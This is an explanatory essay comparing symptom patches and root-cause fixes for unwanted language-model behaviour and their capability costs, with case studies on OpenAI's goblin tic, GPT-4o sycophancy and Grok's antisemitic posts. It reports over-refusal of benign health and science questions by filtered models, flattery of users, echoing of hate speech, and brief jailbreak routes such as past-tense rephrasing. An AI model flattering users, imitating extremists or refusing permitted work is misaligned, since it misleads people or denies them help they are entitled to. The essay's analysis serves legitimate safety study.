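# Symptom patches and root-cause fixes for undesired AI model behaviour, and what each costs in capability

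## Where a model's behaviour comes from and where it can be changed

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on these models. Companies train them first on huge collections of text and then on examples and feedback, but the resulting behaviour is only partly what the companies intended. Models invent facts, flatter their users, write faulty code and sometimes help people who mean harm.

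A developer can try to stop one of these behaviours in two broad ways. A symptom patch blocks or masks the behaviour in the finished product, for example with a filter that stops certain answers. A root-cause fix changes the training data, rewards or instructions that produced the behaviour. Either may make the model less useful, and comparing those losses requires some knowledge of how developers build a model and what happens when somebody types a question into it.

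### How developers build a model

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a long series of small corrections to those weights, made whenever the model's output misses its target. What the model learns is stored in the weights, not in rules written by a programmer. A developer can therefore change the model itself by changing its weights, or leave them alone and change something around the model.

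The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects text from the internet and elsewhere, removes duplicates, and may filter out harmful material or dangerous knowledge. The model is then trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given "captopril lowers blood", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "pressure". Training maximises the sum, over every position t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). This formula does not reward truth, politeness or caution. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, along with the errors and prejudices in the text, because all of these help with prediction. The result is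 a base model, which has learned a lot but does not reliably follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer trains the base model on pairs of requests and good responses, which come from human writers or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The calculation is much the same as before, except that the model now learns to predict the response given the request. It learns to do what the examples show, such as answering medical questions carefully or refusing requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" among that model's training material.

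In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model has no example answer to copy. It writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a numerical reward, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes two possible sources of the reward. One is a reward model, a second neural network that the developer trains on pairs of answers people have compared, so that it can predict which answer a person would prefer. The other is an automatic check, a rule that compares the output with a known correct answer. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming. There is no such simple test for advice on whether two medicines can be taken together safely, so the developer relies more on the reward model there.

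Developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI assesses whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and writes that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour at the end of training. The effects can be unintended. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the growing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models largely to a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. The habit then spread to conversations in which the user had not selected that personality.

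### One question through a deployed system

Suppose a person with high blood pressure asks a chat application, "My doctor has put me on captopril. Is it true that it comes from snake venom, and can I take ibuprofen with it?" The question is benign. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that scientists developed captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A good answer would confirm the link to snake venom and warn that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys.

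The application contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. The order of the parts varies between systems, but the captopril question will typically pass through most of the following.

The question may first go through an input filter, which reads it before the model answers. The crudest kind is a blocklist, which blocks any request containing a word on a fixed list. If "venom" is on the list, the question is blocked. A safety classifier is a smaller trained model that scores the request as a whole, so it has a better chance of distinguishing a patient from someone who wants to poison a person. Filters can also check more than what the user typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's checks also cover memory,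 files and web search results, so a document that the patient attached could trigger a block by itself.

Anthropic's Fable models hand many flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, an arrangement known as fallback. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 ordinary health questions into Claude Fable 5 during the four days in June 2026 when it was first publicly available. The system rerouted 243 of them before any answer appeared. It rerouted none of the questions that the researchers had labelled as being about treatment, though there were only 21 of those. The captopril question might well have got through, then, or its first half might have caused it to be rerouted. Anthropic has since narrowed the classifier.

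If the request passes, the system places it after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or from the operator, the company that runs the application. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own apps start every conversation with one, to supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours. xAI gave Grok 4 Fast a fixed opening passage that restates its safety policy. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model might add an instruction never to discuss drug interactions, and the chatbot would then tell our patient about the snake but not about the ibuprofen. A system can also rewrite the user's message. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recalls that OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL-E 2, adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests because the model mostly drew white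 men when asked for a CEO.

The model then converts the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms and passes to the next. Activations differ for every request, but the weights are the same for all users. The training stages shape the response through these weights, which determine whether the model gives a full answer, gets the interaction wrong, or declines because its fine-tuning included too many refusals of medical questions. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

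Developers can also intervene on the activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations, and adding or subtracting it strengthens or weakens a trait such as flattery. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count steering and monitoring among the main safety uses of research on models' internals. These methods are no longer confined to laboratories. The programmer Jonathon Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 that lists steering vectors as one way of limiting the model's help with building frontier language models. Ready objected that, according to the passage, users would not see this happening. Anthropic now lists such requests among those that visibly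 fall back to another model.

The output filter comes last. It checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can withhold the text or cut it off. In the health study, 21 answers stopped partway. Adiniaev and colleagues considered this more worrying than the rerouting, because the reader gets part of an answer without the qualification that usually follows. For example, an answer about captopril that stopped after "yes, you can take ibuprofen" would be worse than no answer.

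### How long each change takes

The fastest way to change a model's behaviour is to edit the text it is given. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, so that it praised and agreed with users far too readily. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts and found that the old one included the words "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours. This required no training because the company still had the earlier weights.

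Developers can also change prompts at any time. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had one system prompt at its release in October 2025 and a different one in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*).

A learned filter takes longer to change. To narrow its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. This took "several weeks" and left the main model's weights unchanged. Filters can also make two products out of one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card published with the release, describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as having the same underlying weights, with extra safeguards on Fable.

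The best public timings for retraining come from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model with 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights) took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine, much of it spent on evaluation and repeated runs with different settings. These figures somewhat understate the work involved, since they leave out the research that produced the recipe. The model is also small by the standards of the leading companies, whose pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training (the stages after pretraining), so a couple of months per round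 seems a fair guess for a commercial product.

| Where | What the developer can change | Rough time | Does it alter the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The text from which the model learns | Weeks or months, and then every later stage again | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples | The sample responses, including refusals | Days of computing; weeks or months with new data and testing | Yes |
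| Rewards | The reward model, the automatic checks and their relative weighting | Days of computing; weeks or months with redesign and testing | Yes |
| Blocklist | The listed words | Minutes | No |
| Safety classifier, on requests or answers | The score that triggers a block; the rules and training data | Minutes for the score; weeks for retraining | No, only the classifier's own |
| System prompt | The wording of the instructions | Minutes to edit, hours to release | No |
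| Activations | A steering vector added or removed as the model runs | No retraining; the time goes on finding and testing the vector | No |
| Choice of model | Which model answers, or a return to an older version | About a day for OpenAI's full rollback | No, the system uses a different set |

A developer's choice of fix can depend on timing. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, so it added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of its coding tool.

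The changes differ in reach as well as speed. Updates to the system prompt in Anthropic's apps do not apply to customers who use the model through its programming interface. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, users can run the weights without the original developer's prompt or filters. Changes to the weights are included in the download, but users can weaken any safeguards by training the model further.

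The table's last column doesn't quite separate root-cause fixes from symptom patches. Reinforcement learning from human feedback alters the weights, but Biderman and colleagues put it in the same class as input and output filters when developers use it to correct a finished model without asking how the behaviour arose.

### Malfunction and misuse

Undesired behaviour comes in two kinds. The first is malfunction, where the model fails the person using it. A model malfunctions if it assures our patient that captopril and ibuprofen are safe to combine, or invents a dose, because both the patient and the developer wanted the answer to be correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice as malfunctions. GPT-4o's flattery also counts as one, even though some users enjoyed it.

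In misuse, the model does what the user asks, but the user's purpose is harmful. For example, someone who intends to poison a relative might ask how to isolate the component of venom that makes blood pressure collapse, and an accurate, complete answer would help them do it. Making the model more competent helps with most malfunctions, but it makes misuse more dangerous. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 broad biology filters because the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

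Before the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the company's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural faults such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

With misuse, the user's purpose also matters but seldom shows in the text, a problem that malfunction mostly does not raise. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A toxicologist and a poisoner could send identical questions about snake venom, and a filter that reads only the question cannot tell them apart.

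## What separates a symptom patch from a root-cause fix

A root-cause fix changes whatever produces the undesired behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer arises, while a symptom patch leaves that cause in place. The distinction doesn't depend on where in the system the developer makes the change.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells patients that captopril and ibuprofen are safe to combine. If the model learned this from outdated leaflets in its training data, correcting the leaflets and retraining is a root-cause fix, and a filter that withholds any answer naming both drugs is a patch. If the error instead comes from an instruction in the pharmacy's system prompt to reassure customers, deleting that instruction is the root-cause fix, even though it takes a minute and leaves the weights alone. Training the model to resist the instruction would be a patch, even if it took a month.

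The definitions don't mention the model's usefulness either. If only repairs that preserved usefulness counted as root-cause fixes, patches would reduce usefulness more by definition, and we couldn't test whether they actually do.

### Three tests

A developer often has to act before anyone knows the cause. Three tests of the model's behaviour help to classify the fix afterwards.

The removal test is to take the fix away and see whether the system needed something extra to suppress the behaviour. If the pharmacy switches off its filter, the wrong answer returns the same day. Undoing a root-cause fix also brings the behaviour back, but only because it means restoring the old leaflets and retraining. The test is harder to apply to a change to the weights, which nobody can simply switch off.

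The breadth test checks situations that the fix did not target. A filter for the word "ibuprofen" will miss a patient who uses a brand name or asks about naproxen, a similar painkiller. The test also identifies some symptom patches that alter the model's weights. A developer who trains a model on near-copies of the questions it got wrong may find the same fault in slightly different questions.

The retraining test is to train the next model the same way, including the fix if it was part of the training recipe, and see whether the behaviour appears again. It is slow and expensive but probably the most informative of the three tests, because a filter around the old model doesn't change how the new one is trained.

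A fix can pass one test and fail another, as OpenAI's trouble with goblins shows.

### OpenAI's goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, but did not find this especially alarming. The rise was bigger after GPT-5.4, and a second investigation led to the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

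The Nerdy prompt contained no instruction to mention goblins, so something in training must have linked the two. OpenAI's researchers took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher.

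This left a third of the mentions unexplained, since they came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which playful answers earned higher rewards, and some of those answers contained goblins. The model then wrote more such answers, and some of them became fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. The researchers also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

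An experiment on small open models makes this account more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a version of Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. Training under a "playful mentor" prompt, which is closer to Nerdy, produced a habit mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between it and the rest. But if the researchers had already trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, the gap after later training under other prompts averaged only 4.8 points, down from 63.5. They propose that a shared default persona influences a model's behaviour under every prompt, so a habit that enters the default will appear under all of them.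 OpenAI's loop would have this effect if it carried Nerdy answers into general fine-tuning data.

OpenAI applied four remedies.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the mentions that the Nerdy prompt was causing, but left the habit in the weights and the reward that had taught it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the personality therefore fails the retraining test and is best classed as a symptom patch with a real but local effect.

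OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures. This is a root-cause fix only for models trained afterwards, because removing a reward does not undo what a finished model has learned.

The company filtered examples containing the creature words out of its training data. This is also a root-cause fix, since those examples were part of the loop and helped teach the model to mention goblins. It would have been weak by itself, because the old reward would have kept the model producing new goblins for the next dataset. Filtering the model's answers for the same words would have been a patch, since it would have hidden the goblins without changing what the model had learned.

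The remaining remedy was an instruction OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026) reproduces the line, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Slashdot, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, and the prompts for earlier models do not contain it. The instruction is a symptom patch, and OpenAI even published a command that starts Codex without it, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free".

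Outside evidence on what happens without the instruction is mixed. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service that compares models, confirming the trend in its own traffic, which had no such instruction. The blogger then spent about an hour trying to get GPT-5.5 to mention goblins in short exchanges, and it never did, with or without the Codex prompt. Most of the test questions asked for a single word, which leaves little room for a metaphor, so Arena's traffic seems to be better evidence.

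An instruction may also only partly suppress a trained habit. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. With a system prompt to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

OpenAI's account doesn't report the models' capability before and after any of the four remedies, though the effects were probably small. The Codex instruction is short and has an exception for relevant creatures, so it shouldn't hinder a programmer writing a goblin game. Retiring Nerdy did take away an option that some people had chosen. The blogger also found that GPT-5.5, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. That comparison switched the whole prompt on and off, not just the line about creatures, so the difference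 can't be attributed to the ban. The goblin case is useful for sorting fixes into kinds, but it gives almost no evidence of how much usefulness each kind sacrifices.

OpenAI's account also includes no retraining test result for the two most important fixes, removing the old reward and filtering the training data. It gives no goblin count for a model trained from the beginning with both changes.

### Grok and the instructions that xAI removed

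In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that the cause lay outside the model. The company said that an update to surrounding code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought old instructions back into use. They remained live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

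xAI then ran ablations, which means taking out parts of a system to see which ones matter. It identified three troublesome instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In the company's view, these lines led Grok to echo whatever was in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have declined. xAI deleted the code that had brought them in, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

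If that explanation is right, deleting the instructions was a root-cause fix, and xAI did not need to add another instruction to suppress the behaviour. The deleted instructions had applied across Grok's replies on X, so removing them should help in threads that nobody at xAI had looked at. A new model trained in the same way would not repeat the behaviour unless somebody gave it the same instructions. Retraining Grok to ignore the instructions would have taken far longer and left the faulty code in place.

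The instructions may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. Czopek also pointed to a different instruction in the prompt xAI had updated over the July 4 weekend, one that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a trait of the model than a fault in the code. An instruction to match the tone of a post presumably leads to praise of Hitler only if the model is disposed to produce it.

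So the classification depends on which behaviour the developer wants to stop. Deleting the lines removed the cause of the run of posts on July 8. But if the developer wants to stop Grok from readily imitating extremists when an instruction nudges it that way, the deletion removed only one trigger, and a differently worded prompt might set off the behaviour again. xAI published no measurements that would settle this, and none of any effect on Grok's usefulness. One user complained that the bot had been lobotomised, but a single complaint is weak evidence.

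xAI made a different kind of prompt edit in the same week. Its new model, Grok 4, often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) explains that it had not been instructed to do so. The most likely explanation, suggested by Willison, is that the model inferred it should adopt Musk's opinions from the fact that he owned xAI, the company that built it. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis". This was a patch because it countered the tendency without changing the model that produced it. xAI apparently agreed, since it wrote in a prompt comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

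xAI made both repairs by editing instructions, and each took days at most. It removed a cause of the unwanted behaviour in one case and added an instruction to counteract the behaviour in the other.

When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. Deleting the old instructions could not have prevented this, because the meme started by the offensive posts was already online.

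### The case against fixing models "in post"

Biderman and colleagues think that when a model misbehaves, AI developers tend to ask what further training would get rid of the behaviour. They compare this to film crews fixing a shot "in post", which means leaving a problem for post-production because that is cheaper than solving it on set. They want developers to ask why the model developed the behaviour and how they could have avoided it.

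One argument against symptom patches is that late corrections are brittle. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training, and users can get around that training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Another argument is that patches leave the underlying fault in place. OpenAI's hidden additions to DALL-E 2 prompts did not remove the image generator's bias, and Google Photos responded to an offensive mislabelling by no longer recognising primates at all.

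Their broader complaint is that developers can't forecast a planned model's bias or safety as they can its ability to predict text, which formulas estimate fairly accurately from the model's size and the amount of computing. Without comparable formulas, Biderman and colleagues argue, developers can't anticipate failures, and a correction that works on one model offers limited guidance for the next, larger one. They compare the field to medicine before germ theory, when doctors refined their treatments without knowing what caused disease. They want developers to learn first to predict a model's properties from its training setup, then to step in when training is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

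Developers sometimes try to make a finished model forget text that it has memorised, but this often makes the whole model worse. Biderman and colleagues attribute this to overlap between memorisation and general language ability. They cite experiments in which more than half of the interventions that made a model reproduce memorised words relied only on components that it also uses for language in general. The loss comes from correcting the model late, after the unwanted text has come to rely on these shared components.

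Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering without much theory has worked very well, but they consider the gains fragile. They also accept that companies under pressure to release products can't wait for a science of training, and they describe short-term mitigations as "often necessary". The study of training would supplement those mitigations, not replace them. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.5 fit this view quite well, since the company both added a line to the Codex prompt and changed the training of later models.

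A harder problem for their position is that developers may know where a behaviour comes from and still not know how to change it. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them. Biderman and colleagues point out that matching those proportions in the training data isn't enough, and that no current training method gives the desired result. In this case the developer has no root-cause fix yet and can only choose between patches.

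Their dividing line also differs from the one between patches and root-cause fixes, because it mainly concerns when a correction happens. They treat the stages after pretraining as the place where developers cover problems up. But the goblins came from a faulty reward in reinforcement learning, which is one of those later stages, so the root-cause fix belonged there too. Cleaning up the pretraining data would not have fixed the reward.

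### How far back the cause lies

Every cause has an earlier cause. A model mentions a goblin in an answer because of its weights, which came partly from fine-tuning examples, which came partly from a reward that favoured creatures. Something must have made the reward favour them, but OpenAI does not say what. The reward also followed from the decision to offer a nerdy personality, which itself draws on a long tradition of programmers joking about gremlins. We therefore need a reason to call the reward the root cause, rather than something before it.

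Biderman and colleagues run into the same difficulty with data attribution, which tries to find the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Examples used late in training tend to influence a model more. One method therefore estimates what would happen if a developer reshuffled the data and trained again, while another estimates how much each example influenced this particular model, given the order of its training data. The two methods can identify different examples because they hold different things fixed. More generally, the researchers observe that a deeper scientific theory explains what another takes as its starting point.

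Interventionist accounts of causation, such as James Woodward's (2003), offer a reply to the regress. They build on the idea, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it, that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. The "right way" excludes changes that affect E by some other route. xAI's ablations came close to this ideal because the company varied the instructions and observed the replies. OpenAI's audit of its rewards was less direct because it compared existing answers. The real intervention would be to train a model without the reward and count the goblins in its answers.

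On this view, the weights, the examples and the reward can all be causes, and nobody has to find the earliest one. Which of them to call *the* cause depends on what the person asking can change. R. G. Collingwood, an earlier philosopher in this tradition, gave the example of a car that stops on a hill. The slope and a loose cable both contributed, but the driver can reattach the cable and can't change the slope, so it makes sense to call the loose cable the cause.

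Philosophers disagree about how much this shows. Peter Menzies and Huw Price tied the ordinary notion of cause to people's ability to intervene in the world. Woodward does not require that a human being could carry out the intervention, so on his account the slope is as genuine a cause as the cable. A developer doesn't need to settle this, because on either view the choice among several causes is practical and depends on who is choosing. OpenAI can change a reward, but a company that rents GPT-5.5 for its own product can't, so it has to treat the model's fondness for goblins as a fixed condition, like the slope.

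Fixing an earlier cause is not always better, either. OpenAI could presumably have reduced goblin mentions by deleting every fairy tale and fantasy novel from its pretraining data, but the model would also have known much less about fantasy writers such as Tolkien. Changing the reward was better because it affected little besides the unwanted habit. It therefore makes sense to define a root cause as one that the developer can change, that explains the behaviour across the situations where it appears, and that affects little else.

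An interventionist account of causation seems to count the absence of an output filter as a cause of offensive text reaching users, because switching a filter on changes what they see. The account therefore can't separate patches from root-cause fixes by itself. The difference depends on which effect the developer is trying to explain. A missing filter helps explain why a user saw the text, but not why the model wrote it.

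## What capability cost means and why patches are expected to carry more of it

The capability cost of a fix is the useful performance a model loses because of it. A filter on a pharmacy's chatbot has a capability cost if it stops patients from getting correct answers about captopril, but not if it blocks only answers the pharmacy wanted blocked. The cost can be negative, since some fixes make a model more useful.

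### What a fix can take away

Capability loss is most visible when a benign request gets no proper answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5 switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal response. In an earlier example from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E 2 with cautious safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

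A fix can also worsen the answers it doesn't block. When somebody asked InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) suspect that the model hedged because they had told the people rating answers to reward humility. Users may not notice such losses, as with Fable 5's original hidden limits on help with building frontier language models.

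Some fixes use extra computing and time. LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, found that on several of its tests most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started the analysis. In the median such case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The Decoder reports that customers still pay for rerouted requests. Leike suggests measuring any fall in performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the fixed model must make two attempts and keep the better one to match the old model, it needs 100% more computing. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the increase is 30%. Leike gives 40% for this case because he counts all four attempts.

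Changing a model's weights can remove knowledge or skill. Ouyang and colleagues cite 2021 work in which efforts to make language models less toxic also made them worse at predicting text from under-represented groups.

The last kind of loss is an improvement the developer misses by leaving the cause unfixed. Biderman and colleagues note that Google Photos still can't recognise gorillas more than a decade after it labelled Black people as apes. A system that could reliably tell the two apart would have been better for everyone. Testing a system before and after a patch can't detect this loss, because the patched system may be no worse than it was. Measuring the loss requires comparing the patched system with one whose underlying problem was fixed, and often nobody has built one.

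### The "alignment tax"

Researchers often call this loss of capability an alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was concerned that an AI that robustly tries to do what people want might be less competent than one that doesn't. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists two responses: getting developers to accept the tax, or reducing it.

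Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of a prompt's effect on capability in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave Anthropic's models a prompt of 4,600 words of fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, without changing the weights. Small models then did worse on tests such as writing Python functions, presumably because the prompt confused them. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well with the prompt as without it.

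The best-known example of the term is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using demonstrations and preferences from contractors. It did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the losses on all the affected tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, without making people like the answers less. They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the SQuAD or DROP scores.

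The same training that lowered InstructGPT's scores on public tests made it much more useful to customers. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Public tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. A measure of capability cost therefore needs to weight tasks by how often people want them done.

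Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Leike thinks even a 10% tax, measured as extra computing, could be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor. He notes that two rivals of DALL-E 2 with fewer safeguards were more widely adopted, but adds that the products differed in other ways.

### Comparing fixes at equal suppression

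A comparison of capability costs has to hold constant how much of the undesired behaviour each fix stops, because a fix that does nothing also loses no capability. Suppose a filter stops 99 in 100 harmful answers and lowers the model's score on useful tasks by two points, while retraining stops 60 and doesn't lower the score. This doesn't show that retraining has the lower capability cost, because the developer could make the filter less sensitive until it also stopped only 60, and it would then block fewer benign requests. A fair comparison requires adjusting both fixes until the same amount of harm remains, or measuring each at several strengths and comparing the curves.

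Measuring only how well a fix suppresses a behaviour can mislead. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, a model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic of all, but people also liked its continuations of text passages least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

Measuring the behaviour is difficult too, because a loss of capability can be mistaken for a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions answered these requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether a response is safe, marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can hardly help anyone do harm.

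Published results are hard to rank. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for keeping a model safe while a customer fine-tunes it, were tested with different training settings, harmful questions and judges. They recommend first choosing the settings that make a model good at its intended task, then comparing safety.

### The cost of a blocking filter

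The cost of a filter is simple enough to derive. Let x be a benign task, drawn from the requests people really make, and let g(x) be the probability that the filter fires on it. Without the filter, the model would score s(x), on a scale from 0 to 1. When the filter fires, the user gets a refusal or another model's answer, which scores r(x). The expected score with the filter is

(1 − g(x)) · s(x) + g(x) · r(x)

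Subtracting s(x) and averaging over all benign tasks gives the change:

−E[g(s − r)]

Suppose the filter fires on 2% of benign tasks and the model would score 0.80 on each. If a refusal scores 0, the average loss is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, or 1.6 points out of 100. If the filter instead sends those tasks to a weaker model that scores 0.70, the average loss is 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.002, an eighth as much.

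In tests of Anthropic's models, falling back to weaker models saved much more capability on one benchmark than on another. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, with weaker models taking over when Fable refused. The score falls to 79.03% if the 23 tasks out of 267 that involved a fallback are counted as failures. That difference is 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 succeeded and r was about 0.70. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback and only 32 of those succeeded, so r was about 0.16.

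An average can hide a large loss for users in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Vals AI's scores for the original Fable 5 with and without refusals counted as failures. Counting them barely changed the overall index (74.92% against 75.14%), but on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The measured rate of fallback also depends on the choice of tasks. Anthropic expected fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded it in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly in science.

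These figures compare refusal with fallback. The full capability cost also depends on s, the score the model would have had on the same tasks with no filter. Outside testers couldn't measure s at launch because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, the version of the model with some safeguards lifted. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's own results, reports that Fable 5 was only slightly behind Mythos 5 on almost all the coding tests. That was despite a fallback in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials.

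The formula needs another term for fixes that also alter the answers that get through. If those answers now score s′(x), the total change is

E[(1 − g)(s′ − s)] − E[g(s − r)]

A pure filter leaves s′ equal to s, so only the second part remains. A retrained model without a filter has g = 0, so the change is E[s′ − s], which can be positive or negative. Repairs therefore have more room both to help and to do damage. A botched retraining can make every answer worse, while a filter that fires on 2% of benign tasks can't lower capability by more than 0.02 on this scale, whichever tasks those are, as long as r is never below zero.

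### When declining beats answering

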